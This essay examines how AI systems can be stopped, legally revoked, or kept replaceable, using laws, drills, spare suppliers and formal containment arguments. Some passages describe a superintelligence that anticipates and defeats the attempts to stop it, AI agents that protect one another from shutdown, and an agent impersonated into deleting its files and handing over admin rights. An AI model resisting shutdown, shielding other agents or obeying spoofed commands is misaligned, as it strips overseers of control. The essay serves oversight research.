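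The benefits agency could pass by publishing a short statement. Its chief executive has had the power to suspend the system since 1 March. Last quarter, staff challenged eleven decisions about how the agency uses the system, and she changed four. In a drill one Sunday in May, with the national auditor watching, payments stopped nineteen minutes after her call. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of changed decisions is the most informative figure here, since it shows that objections have an effect before anyone needs to stop the system.

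The drill matters because people with clear authority often fail to use it. Pilots have the training, instruments and authority to abandon a landing, and are required to do so if their approach to the runway becomes unstable. According to Flight Safety Foundation research that Perez cites, they abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Naming one person also carries a risk. Perez describes a worry in the literature on human oversight that the person in charge becomes a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame without real control. If the chief executive can't understand the system's logs and has no budget to hire someone who can, publishing her name mainly protects the supplier. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a record of each important decision before anyone acts on it: who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still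 undo it. A later review would judge the decision on what people knew at the time, not on how it turned out. They also want the challenger's pay and promotion not to depend on the decision going ahead.

Their first step is only publication, which a company can start or abandon on its own. They accept that contracts and laws must follow before an outsider has the power to stop anything.

### What present law provides

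Few laws yet set binding requirements for stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own frameworks, and found such requirements in seven, counting enacted laws that had not yet taken effect. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU's act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The other four restrict a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or revoking a customer's licence. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

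The count depends partly on Perez's decision to exclude laws that govern activities AI entered later, such as vehicle codes. Regulators in some industries can stop an AI system without any AI law. California, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. A general-purpose agent that books travel, writes code and moves money has no such industry regulator.

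Vietnam's law assigns responsibility more completely than the other national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall. Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because any agency head may make the request, no particular agency is responsible for making it.

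The best-known provision is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, which requires that a high-risk system let the person overseeing it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Systems that decide claims for public benefits are high-risk under the Act. Once the duty applies, the supplier of such a system in the EU must build the button, and the agency using the system must assign somebody to oversee it. The Act does not specify who may order that person to press the button or on what evidence, and it gives no public authority power over it.

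Article 26(5) separately requires the agency to suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The supplier writes those instructions, and the agency must judge for itself whether the condition is met. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger.

Despite Perez's point about the button, public authorities can still have a system stopped, though more slowly. If a national regulator finds that a system presents a risk, it can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, and recall includes disabling its use. But the regulator can allow the operator up to fifteen working days, and at 200,000 payments a day the benefits system would make three million payments in that time.

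The Act doesn't define a safe state either. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for securing a train after it has stopped. An equivalent rule for the benefits agency might require staff to cancel queued payments and reconcile the accounts before they call the system stopped.

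### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no AI law that lets officials halt a running system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 to create one. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take proportionate action, from slowing the system to stopping it. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

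The bill also gives a developer 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which the developer must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the developer can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A developer that files at the last minute could therefore wait a week for its first answer, which is quick for a government department but a long time for anyone whose income depends on the system.

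Perez sees gaps in the bill. The Secretary can act only after an incident, not when one is imminent. She can give orders to the developer but not to the companies that supply its computing power. Her orders have no time limit, and the bill sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

By early October 2026, the House had referred the bill to a subcommittee, but it had not become law. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* reported in September that members of both parties have introduced kill-switch bills, but some Republican senators are opposed. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider the risk that it would disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

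Governments rely on powers designed for other purposes. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. In Britain, Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls the legal grounds for a government shutdown "muddled and fragmented". The Export Control Act 2002 could cover some AI, but its main purpose is to stop risky technology from leaving the country, which wouldn't help a minister whose own agency runs the faulty system. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026.

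### Legal revocation and removal of access

Legal revocation ends a system's right to act for someone, while removing its access ends its ability to do so. Either can happen without the other, and American courts have dealt with both situations.

LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that was collecting data from its site. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and a federal appeals court upheld the injunction twice. More than five years after the dispute began, a court enforced LinkedIn's contractual ban on such data collection, and the companies settled on a permanent injunction against hiQ. For most of that time, LinkedIn was technically able to keep hiQ out but had no settled legal right to do so. A bank that cut off the benefits system on its own suspicion might face a similar lawsuit from the agency or the supplier.

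By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission clearly had the authority to order Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. But anyone can copy a model quickly, and outsiders can't readily confirm that every copy is gone, so the Commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement.

Revocation can also be valid but narrow. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

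Cutting the electricity also raises legal complications. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped system's power quickly. If private companies wouldn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. The paper also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This is a fair criticism of the whole approach, because even a perfectly drafted power to order a stop doesn't ensure that anyone can carry out the order.

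The benefits agency's contract with the bank could require the bank to refuse the system's payments as soon as it receives a verified suspension order, and protect the bank from liability for obeying. Even without the bank's help, legal revocation would give the agency grounds to recover payments made afterward and to sue a supplier that kept the system running.

### Authority that ends by default

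Legal authority can expire, like a credential or a chip licence. A Roman dictator's term was limited to six months, so nobody needed the courage or the votes to remove him. But the limit depended on people honouring it. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC without a fixed term, and Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC.

Suppose a statute gives the benefits system authority for twelve months at a time, and the legislature must vote to renew it. The credentials that the bank issues to the system expire on the same day as that authority. If the legislature does nothing, the system can no longer pay people, legally or technically. The agency and the supplier therefore have to show that the system should continue for another year, whereas under an open-ended grant its critics would have to show that it should stop. Because the credentials expire too, enforcing the time limit doesn't depend on the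 system's compliance.

Fixed terms can fail because legislators may renew them without reading anything, especially if nobody else can pay the claims. Perez similarly argues that the value of chips that need periodic licences depends on who decides on renewal and what evidence that person sees. An annual vote based on the supplier's own report would leave the supplier with most of the power it had before.

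Emergency powers to stop a system also need limits. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency can issue an emergency order when a lawsuit isn't practicable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. Under a similar proposal by Perez for AI, officials who order a system interrupted would have to give their reasons and set out the conditions for resuming. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary.

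If nobody acts, the system stops when its authority expires but starts again when an order to stop it expires. An official who missed a deadline could therefore put the system back to work with its fault unrepaired.

Aviation regulators avoid this by making an aircraft's return to service depend on its repair. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return, and lifted the prohibition in November 2020 once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. This protects passengers well, but it gives the regulator a power with no end date, which is what Perez wants to avoid. An expiry date makes more sense where officials are likely to abuse the power, and a repair condition where the machine is the greater danger. A legislature could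 combine the two by letting the minister suspend the benefits system for fourteen days and leaving any longer suspension to a different body.

### Who checks the holder of the switch

Anyone who can stop the benefits system can also stop people's payments. A month before an election, a minister could suspend it in a region that votes for her opponents, then blame a technical fault. A more reliable switch would be more useful to her.

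Discussing the AI Kill Switch Act, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a government-mandated switch over any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also sees such a switch as a threat to free speech. In 2010 American politicians considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies. The effort failed partly because people feared that government control of the internet would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

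Thierer also thinks the bill would give false assurance, because companies that might have competed on safety would do only what the government's standard requires. He doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough against a real intrusion, and points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Reason compares the bill with American drone rules, and blames the years of approvals they required for China's dominance of the drone market. That comparison seems weak, because waiting years for permission to operate is a different burden from keeping a means of shutdown. Thierer's point about false assurance is better, because a company could satisfy a duty to "maintain the capability" with a document and an untested switch. The observed drills that Rosenbacke and colleagues want would expose some of this, but wouldn't make a company do more than pass the drill.

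Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name the Secretary of Homeland Security and require an incident first, but it gives her wide discretion over how much to shut off, limited mainly by a requirement that her action be proportionate.

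Outsiders can also abuse a stop switch. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys every request to stop is easy to sabotage. Perez therefore wants a check independent of the agent to verify who sent a command and whether that person has the authority to give it.

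Dividing the power among several people is the usual protection against a bad official, but requiring them all to agree makes an urgent stop harder. It may be better to require less agreement for a short stop than for a long one. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that any single station can hold a rocket launch by refusing its approval. Similarly, any one of three senior officials could suspend the benefits system for a day. Two would have to agree to extend the suspension to a week, and anything longer would need a court.

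How many people should have the power to order a stop depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused just over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A railway can tolerate that in return for letting every passenger raise the alarm. A day without benefit payments does far more harm, so a benefits agency should let all its caseworkers recommend a stop but only a few officials order one.

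Courts can check those officials, but usually after the damage is done. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this wasn't contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order. Meanwhile rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt. A law on stopping AI could at least prevent an official from reissuing a blocked order without new evidence.

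Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come only from the minister or the supplier. Under the EU's AI Act, a user that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez would require the user to inform both at once. He would also require the authorities to evaluate credible evidence from users and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. At the benefits agency, this would give the caseworker's forty refused claims the standing as evidence that her contract denied them.

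Rules for resuming limit the minister's power as well, because she can't prolong a suspension by inventing new conditions. They also limit the supplier, which can't get the system restarted just by promising that it has fixed the fault. The agency could write the restart test before it needs one. For instance, the supplier might have to rerun a thousand old claims from seasonal workers, and an auditor whom neither the minister nor the supplier can dismiss would compare the results with experienced caseworkers' decisions. If that took three weeks, claimants would still need their money in the meantime.

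## The case for keeping every AI system replaceable

An auditor can spend three weeks testing the benefits system only if claimants can get their money some other way. Otherwise, the minister will restart it before the auditor has finished. Some writers on AI governance therefore focus mostly on the service that surrounds an AI system. They argue that authority stops being revocable once withdrawing it causes more disruption than people will tolerate, even if the off switch works and the law is clear. The remedy is to keep every AI system replaceable, so that the service can continue after any one of them is removed.

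*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) compares two imaginary hospitals. In the first, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the second, switching to another system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence against the current one. The first hospital lacks what Tran calls retained option value, the practical scope for changing course after committing resources. An institution might keep that scope by being able to modify the system, switch suppliers, return to a simpler process, or continue the service without AI.

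Customers can lose a leading model at short notice, as they did when Anthropic obeyed the export-control order of 12 June 2026. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. According to *The Law of Stop*, one of the two withdrawn models, Claude Fable 5, returned worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days. It had been public for only three days before the order, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. The withdrawal would have been much more disruptive for an agency that had used the same model for five years.

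### How dependence forms

Suppose the benefits agency began with 3,000 caseworkers and used the system only for simple renewals. When the system failed one morning, the caseworkers took over the renewals by noon. Five years later, the system decides every claim, and 150 caseworkers remain to answer complaints. The agency can no longer manage without the system, although nobody decided that this should happen.

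People can lose the skills for a task before an AI system can do it well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and workers stop learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the loss continues after automation begins. Institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck bypass it, and each time they do, they become less able to exercise it. At the agency, the remaining caseworkers see only complaints, and after a few years they may no longer know what an ordinary claim looks like.

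The agency's data and procedures also become tailored to one supplier. According to Tran, an essential service that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the services that check identities and monitor performance, rebuild any customised models, and retrain staff.

Meanwhile, other organisations start to use the system's decisions. The housing office accepts them as proof of low income, schools use them to award free meals, and an electricity company uses them to set discounts. None of these organisations has a contract with the supplier, and some may not know that an AI system is involved. The minister might not learn that they rely on the system until she suspends it.

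Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that technological lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, organisational routines, the need to coordinate with others, and sometimes accident. American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them standard. Jedlička also expects dependence to gain political defenders. Employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers could form a bloc with an interest in keeping the systems running. At the agency, the defenders might include the supplier's local workforce and their member of parliament.

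### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think the same process could happen to whole societies. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and markets need their labour. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, every state could become less dependent on its citizens and less responsive to them.

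People's combined influence could decline even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the decline could become effectively irreversible and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a shift of burden from the economy to the state, and their argument applies directly to a benefits agency. If automation puts many people out of work, the state can support them with benefits, but it then collects less tax from them and needs their cooperation less, while they need the state more. The payment system also becomes harder to switch off, because more households have no other income.

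According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. The paper adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the arrangement. Keeping AI systems replaceable is one of those ways. An agency could still rely heavily on AI, but it would have an alternative to return to.

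Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People resist automation, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to automate at the same speed or lose control together. This makes a steady worldwide slide into dependence less likely. But a strike works because employers need the strikers. The agency's 3,000 caseworkers could have stopped payments in the first year, whereas in the fifth year a strike by the remaining 150 would only leave complaints unanswered. Differences between countries are a more durable protection, because a country that has kept its caseworkers could help train another country's.

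Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. It also asks whether people could deal with problems as they emerge. Handing over decisions is compatible with replaceability. If the system judges claims better than caseworkers do, the agency should probably let it judge nearly all of them, and can still keep a way to take the work back. Dealing with problems as they emerge is a reasonable hope in the first year, when taking the work back takes only a morning. By the fifth year, taking it back means recruiting and training thousands of people, so the agency has to preserve its alternatives before it has evidence that it needs them.

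AI advisers might warn people in time, but people might still fail to act together. Commenting on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replies, without being certain, that even AI representatives fully aligned with the people they serve might not solve collective action problems. The disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, towns in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to reach a settlement. Dependence on AI can be a problem of this kind, because every company might prefer that all companies keep trained staff in reserve, but none wants to be the only one paying for them.

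### Suppliers the agency can leave

Tran judges whether an alternative is usable for a specific decision, given an acceptable level of service, the resources available and a time limit. A plan to change suppliers within two years doesn't help if rent is due on Friday. Tran treats a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know the work as good evidence that an institution can leave its supplier, and a list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate as weaker evidence. A domestic supplier isn't necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one, although governments often buy from domestic suppliers in the name of sovereignty.

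The agency could divide its claims among several suppliers and require all of them to accept claims and return decisions in one published format. It would keep its own copy of the data and its own written version of the rules, so that a new supplier could start without the old one's help. The agency would then depend on a format that nobody owns, which is much safer than depending on a company. Railways that adopted the standard gauge became dependent on it in the same way, but they could buy locomotives from any company that built for it.

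An agency first has to know what it depends on. Security executives interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advise organisations to list the AI models in their essential processes, each model's provider, and the data and systems connected to it. They expect smaller companies to be at greater risk in a shutdown, because these companies have less money to spread across different models and are likely to depend on the same ones. Tran finds similar concentration among suppliers, with a few large firms providing much of the cloud infrastructure and model access that American public agencies use. An agency with five suppliers may therefore have fewer than five independent systems.

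### How much spare capacity is enough

A long-standing rule requires electricity grid operators to keep enough reserve that the grid can lose any single component, including the largest generating unit, and still supply its customers. They don't have to predict which component will fail or why.

Suppose five AI systems each handle 20% of the agency's claims. If the agency withdraws one, the other four must handle 25% each, which is a quarter more work than before. To be ready for that, each has to run at no more than 80% of its capacity on an ordinary day. The reserve grows quickly if the agency wants to survive larger losses:

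| Systems lost | Share of claims for each remaining system | Increase in its work | Highest safe load on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| Two of five | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Three of five | 50% | 150% | 40% |

Now suppose that two of the five suppliers built their products on the same base model, and its developer withdraws it. The agency loses both systems, and the other three must handle about 67% more claims than before. The largest unit the agency could lose was the shared model, which handled 40% of the claims. If the agency had treated each product as a separate unit, it would have arranged a reserve of only 25%. The three remaining systems could then handle only three-quarters of the claims, leaving 50,000 of the 200,000 daily payments undecided. The same applies to two systems that share a cloud provider.

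Unequal shares cause a similar problem. If one system handles 60% of claims and four others handle 10% each, the agency has five suppliers, but losing the biggest would force each of the others to do two and a half times its normal work. Limiting the share of claims that any one base model handles would therefore protect the agency better than requiring a minimum number of suppliers.

AI is in one respect easier to back up than electricity generation, because a supplier can rent more chips at short notice instead of keeping a reserve idle. But after a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, every customer of the withdrawn model looks for a substitute on the same day. If ten agencies have named the same second supplier and it can take on only one, nine have no fallback. A grid operator can add up the reserve for the whole network, but each agency sees only its own contracts. A regulator could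 do this for AI if agencies had to report their backup suppliers.

### Fallbacks that use no AI

Several AI systems can still become unavailable at once, through a shared flaw or a government order that covers them all. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going during an AI-related interruption. They would have to provide only the minimum service set by their sector's rules, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. The supervising authority would also need a plan for operating without the systems it might order stopped.

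Perez finds no such duty in current law. American continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking cover emergencies and recovery, but don't require anyone to be able to provide the service without AI. The EU's AI Act says only that redundancy may be one way to make a high-risk system robust. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security should consider requiring measures such as switching to a backup system or reverting to an earlier version.

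A minimum service can need far fewer staff than a full replacement. Suppose a caseworker can decide twenty claims a day. If the benefits system makes 200,000 payments a day, replacing it completely would take 10,000 caseworkers. But most payments go to people who received one last month. In an emergency, the agency could use ordinary banking software to pay them the same amount again from a stored list, and correct any differences later. If only 4,000 payments a day are for new claims or changed circumstances, 200 caseworkers could handle those.

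These caseworkers need regular practice. The agency could give them 4,000 randomly chosen claims a day, 2% of the total, and compare their decisions with the system's. That would keep their skills current and produce evidence about the system's errors that doesn't come from the supplier. This works for benefit claims because people can still judge them. Where an AI system does something no person can do, the minimum service has to use a simpler method or go without that function.

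The stored list has to be trustworthy too. If the system has been wrongly rejecting seasonal workers since January, a list from March will leave them out. Perez wants institutions to keep essential records offline, where an AI agent can't alter or delete them, and to test whether staff can restore them. He would also give individuals the right to keep copies of their own critical medical and financial records where the agent can't reach them. For some actions, he would require a delay before an instruction takes irreversible effect, so that an authorised person could intervene. For example, the agency might hold payments to newly opened bank accounts overnight. He would limit such delays to actions harmful enough to justify them, since a late payment can also do harm.

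An untested fallback may not work. In a survey by Kiteworks, which sells security software, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals reported that their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent. Kiteworks had forecast 60%, according to ITPro. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but even a much lower figure would be worrying. The question also covered only stopping an agent, which is easier than replacing it.

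The agency's drill in May also tested only the stop. In a withdrawal drill, the agency would take one system away for a working day and measure how many claimants got the right amount on time. Occasionally it should take all its AI systems away. But short drills can hide how large a backlog would become. A fallback that handles 80% of the normal load leaves 40,000 payments undone on the first day, which staff might clear over a weekend. After fifteen working days, the backlog is 600,000. The agency therefore needs to rehearse, in at least one region, for as long as it expects a suspension to last.

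### More systems mean more places to stop

Dividing the work among several systems makes each one easier to do without, but it also gives officials more systems to stop. With one supplier, the minister only has to make one telephone call, but with five she has to deal with five contracts and five sets of credentials. Perez counts at least six places where people can interrupt a single AI agent, so five entirely separate systems would have at least thirty, and different companies may control them.

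Getting so many parties to act together is hard. Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in November 2008, took a volunteer coalition of antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. One participant recalled that the coalition couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. Perez doesn't think a single authority would remove the difficulty, since it would still have to reach every site, act in the right order and check that each stop had worked. Dividing the power among several agencies would add the work of coordinating them.

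Five systems will probably also need stopping more often than one. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of needing suspension in any year. An agency with five would then have about a 41% chance of at least one suspension in a given year. But each suspension would affect only a fifth of the claims, and the other systems could take those over. Frequent suspensions also give staff practice, and small ones let officials act on weaker evidence because a mistaken stop does little harm.

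Concentration helps more when a fault runs through every system, or when AI agents protect one another from shutdown. In those cases the minister wants one place from which she can stop everything. The benefits agency can have that and still use five suppliers, if all five need approval from a single gateway for every payment. The authorisation server that issues the payment tokens could be that gateway, since it can refuse tokens to one system or to all of them.

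The agency would then depend on the gateway, which is better than depending on an AI system because engineers can understand and duplicate a small program of fixed rules far more easily. The agency could keep a second gateway, written by different people, and switch to it once a month. The limits on the minister's power to suspend the system would have to cover the gateway too.

This solution suits benefits systems because they do most of their good or harm through payments. A general-purpose agent that sends messages, writes code and trades shares does not act through a single gateway. Making such agents replaceable does make them harder to stop. Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party whose cooperation would be needed to stop the agent. Such a plan would avoid the weakness of the Conficker coalition, but only for companies subject to the same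 law.

### Cost and competition

Replaceability costs money every year, and the benefit may come only once in decades. Tran accepts that keeping staff, testing migrations and maintaining fallbacks can reduce short-term efficiency, and that institutions can't remove every dependency. Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on how likely a withdrawal is and how much damage it would do. Suppose the fallback costs the agency €15 million a year, and a sudden withdrawal without it would cost the country €400 million. If the fallback prevented all of that loss, it would pay for itself as long as such withdrawals happened more often than about once every 27 years. This calculation leaves out the fallback's effect on the supplier, which has more reason to fix the system's faults when the minister can credibly threaten to suspend it.

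Competition makes it harder to accept such costs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep strict human oversight may fall behind those that hand more control to AI, perhaps until they can't compete at all. A company that pays for idle staff and a second supplier has the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, because a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning could lose ground to one that uses AI instead.

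In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) replies that resilience can be a competitive advantage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If AI accidents become normal, Jackson argues, companies and countries should judge AI by its benefits over many years minus the harm from accidents. A company or country that adopts AI later but recovers from accidents better could overtake an early leader that suffers heavy losses.

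That could happen, but Jackson's case rests on hypothetical scenarios, not measured results. A careful company has to survive long enough for its rivals' accidents to matter. Its rivals also have to be harmed by those accidents, and often they won't be. When a benefits system fails, claimants miss their rent while the supplier may lose only a contract. Companies are therefore likely to keep less in reserve than the public needs. A legal minimum such as the one Perez proposes would help, because every competitor in the country would have to pay for it, but it would do little about rivals in countries without one.

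The benefits agency has no competitors, so it can be slower and more careful than a private company. It faces pressure instead from the finance ministry, which will see 200 extra salaries in every budget but may go many years without seeing the AI system withdrawn. The legislature could protect those posts by renewing the system's authority each year only if the agency had passed a withdrawal drill.

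## The case that external control fails against a far more capable system

A withdrawal drill shows whether the benefits agency can manage without a system that doesn't resist being withdrawn. Some writers think no drill, statute or switch would control a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Such a system could work out how officials were likely to stop it and act first. If these writers are right, external control keeps authority revocable only while AI systems are fairly weak. People would then have to make powerful systems willing to accept correction, keep important decisions away from them, or not build them.

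### Controlling capability and shaping motivation

Nick Bostrom gave the debate its standard vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists his main methods of each kind. Under capability control, people can box a system in by restricting its senses and means of action, make it depend on rewards they hand out, stunt it with inferior hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger. Under motivation selection, they can program ethical rules into it, teach it to stay within certain limits, give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than theirs, or enhance a mind that is already benign.

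Expiring credentials and chip licences are forms of capability control. Laws and spare suppliers fit this classification less well, because they act mainly on the people and organisations around a system.

Bostrom finds weaknesses in all of these methods. A completely isolated system can't help anyone, and one that can send out answers can influence whoever reads them. A system that works for rewards may doubt that people will deliver them. He regards capability control as a temporary supplement to motivation selection, useful while people work on a system's motives and test the results. He doesn't assume that motives are easy to shape, and gives the example of a system with the task of maximising happiness that destroys all life and runs computer simulations of happy thoughts instead.

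His ranking therefore rests partly on a prediction that people will eventually let a superintelligence out of its box, because they will want more from it than the box allows. That seems plausible. If the benefits agency had a system that checked housing claims but could redesign the whole tax code, the finance ministry would soon have it working on the tax code.

### The argument from the halting problem

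Alfonseca and colleagues go further than Bostrom and argue that containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a machine that runs a program on information about the world and acts on the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to determine whether running the program would do harm, and they prove that no general procedure can determine this.

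Their proof depends on a result by Alan Turing. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing showed that no single procedure can tell which will happen for every program and every input. If somebody claimed to have such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies it to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will finish, and finishing otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it wouldn't work for every program.

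Alfonseca and colleagues turn a test for harm into a test for finishing:

1. Take any program and any input for it.
2. Write a second program that runs the first one in isolation and, if the first one finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people only if the first one finishes.
4. A perfect test for harm, applied to the second program, would therefore reveal whether the first one finishes.
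5. No procedure can reveal that for every program, so no perfect test for harm exists.

They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program. A perfect containment strategy would then need the test they have just shown to be impossible.

The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only a test that works on every possible program, and the benefits agency has just one system to contain. Some programs are still predictable under Turing's result. A program that prints one word and stops, for example, will obviously finish. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss some tiny abstract computers with five working states. In 2016 about forty of these were still unresolved, because mathematicians believed they would never stop but couldn't prove it. An online collaboration settled every remaining case in 2024, although no general method can exist. People who think external control will fail can fairly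 reply that this took decades, and that any commercial AI system is vastly more complicated.

Designers can also choose systems that are easier to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment. They argue that designers should build systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simple case in which a separate program checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. As long as the model always finishes its computation, the combined system never produces anything the checker would reject.

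The agency's payment gateway could refuse any payment to an unregistered account, any payment above €5,000, and all payments after the day's total reaches a fixed limit. The gateway doesn't need to predict what the system will do or understand why it proposed a payment, and the gateway can always refuse, which is harmless.

Such a gateway would refuse some harmless payments, so it wouldn't satisfy Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which requires the strategy to permit everything harmless. The minister can accept that. Their theorem rules out a test that classifies every program correctly, but it allows one that errs only by refusing harmless programs.

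Melo and colleagues see two limits to their filter. Somebody has to write the judge, and defining harm is much harder than capping a payment. The filter also checks one output at a time, but an agent acts repeatedly, and outputs that each pass the check could still add up to harm. An agent might also never finish, which would make its behaviour undecidable again, so they propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. The usage allowance in Petrie's chips is roughly this kind of counter, and it works whatever program the chip is running.

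Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate some of this. They note that engineers already verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics and poverty. This may be true, but like Bostrom's remark about the sealed box, it is a claim about how much usefulness people will give up for safety, not about computability. They also accept that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that such confidence would extend to a superintelligence, and say computability theory can't settle the matter.

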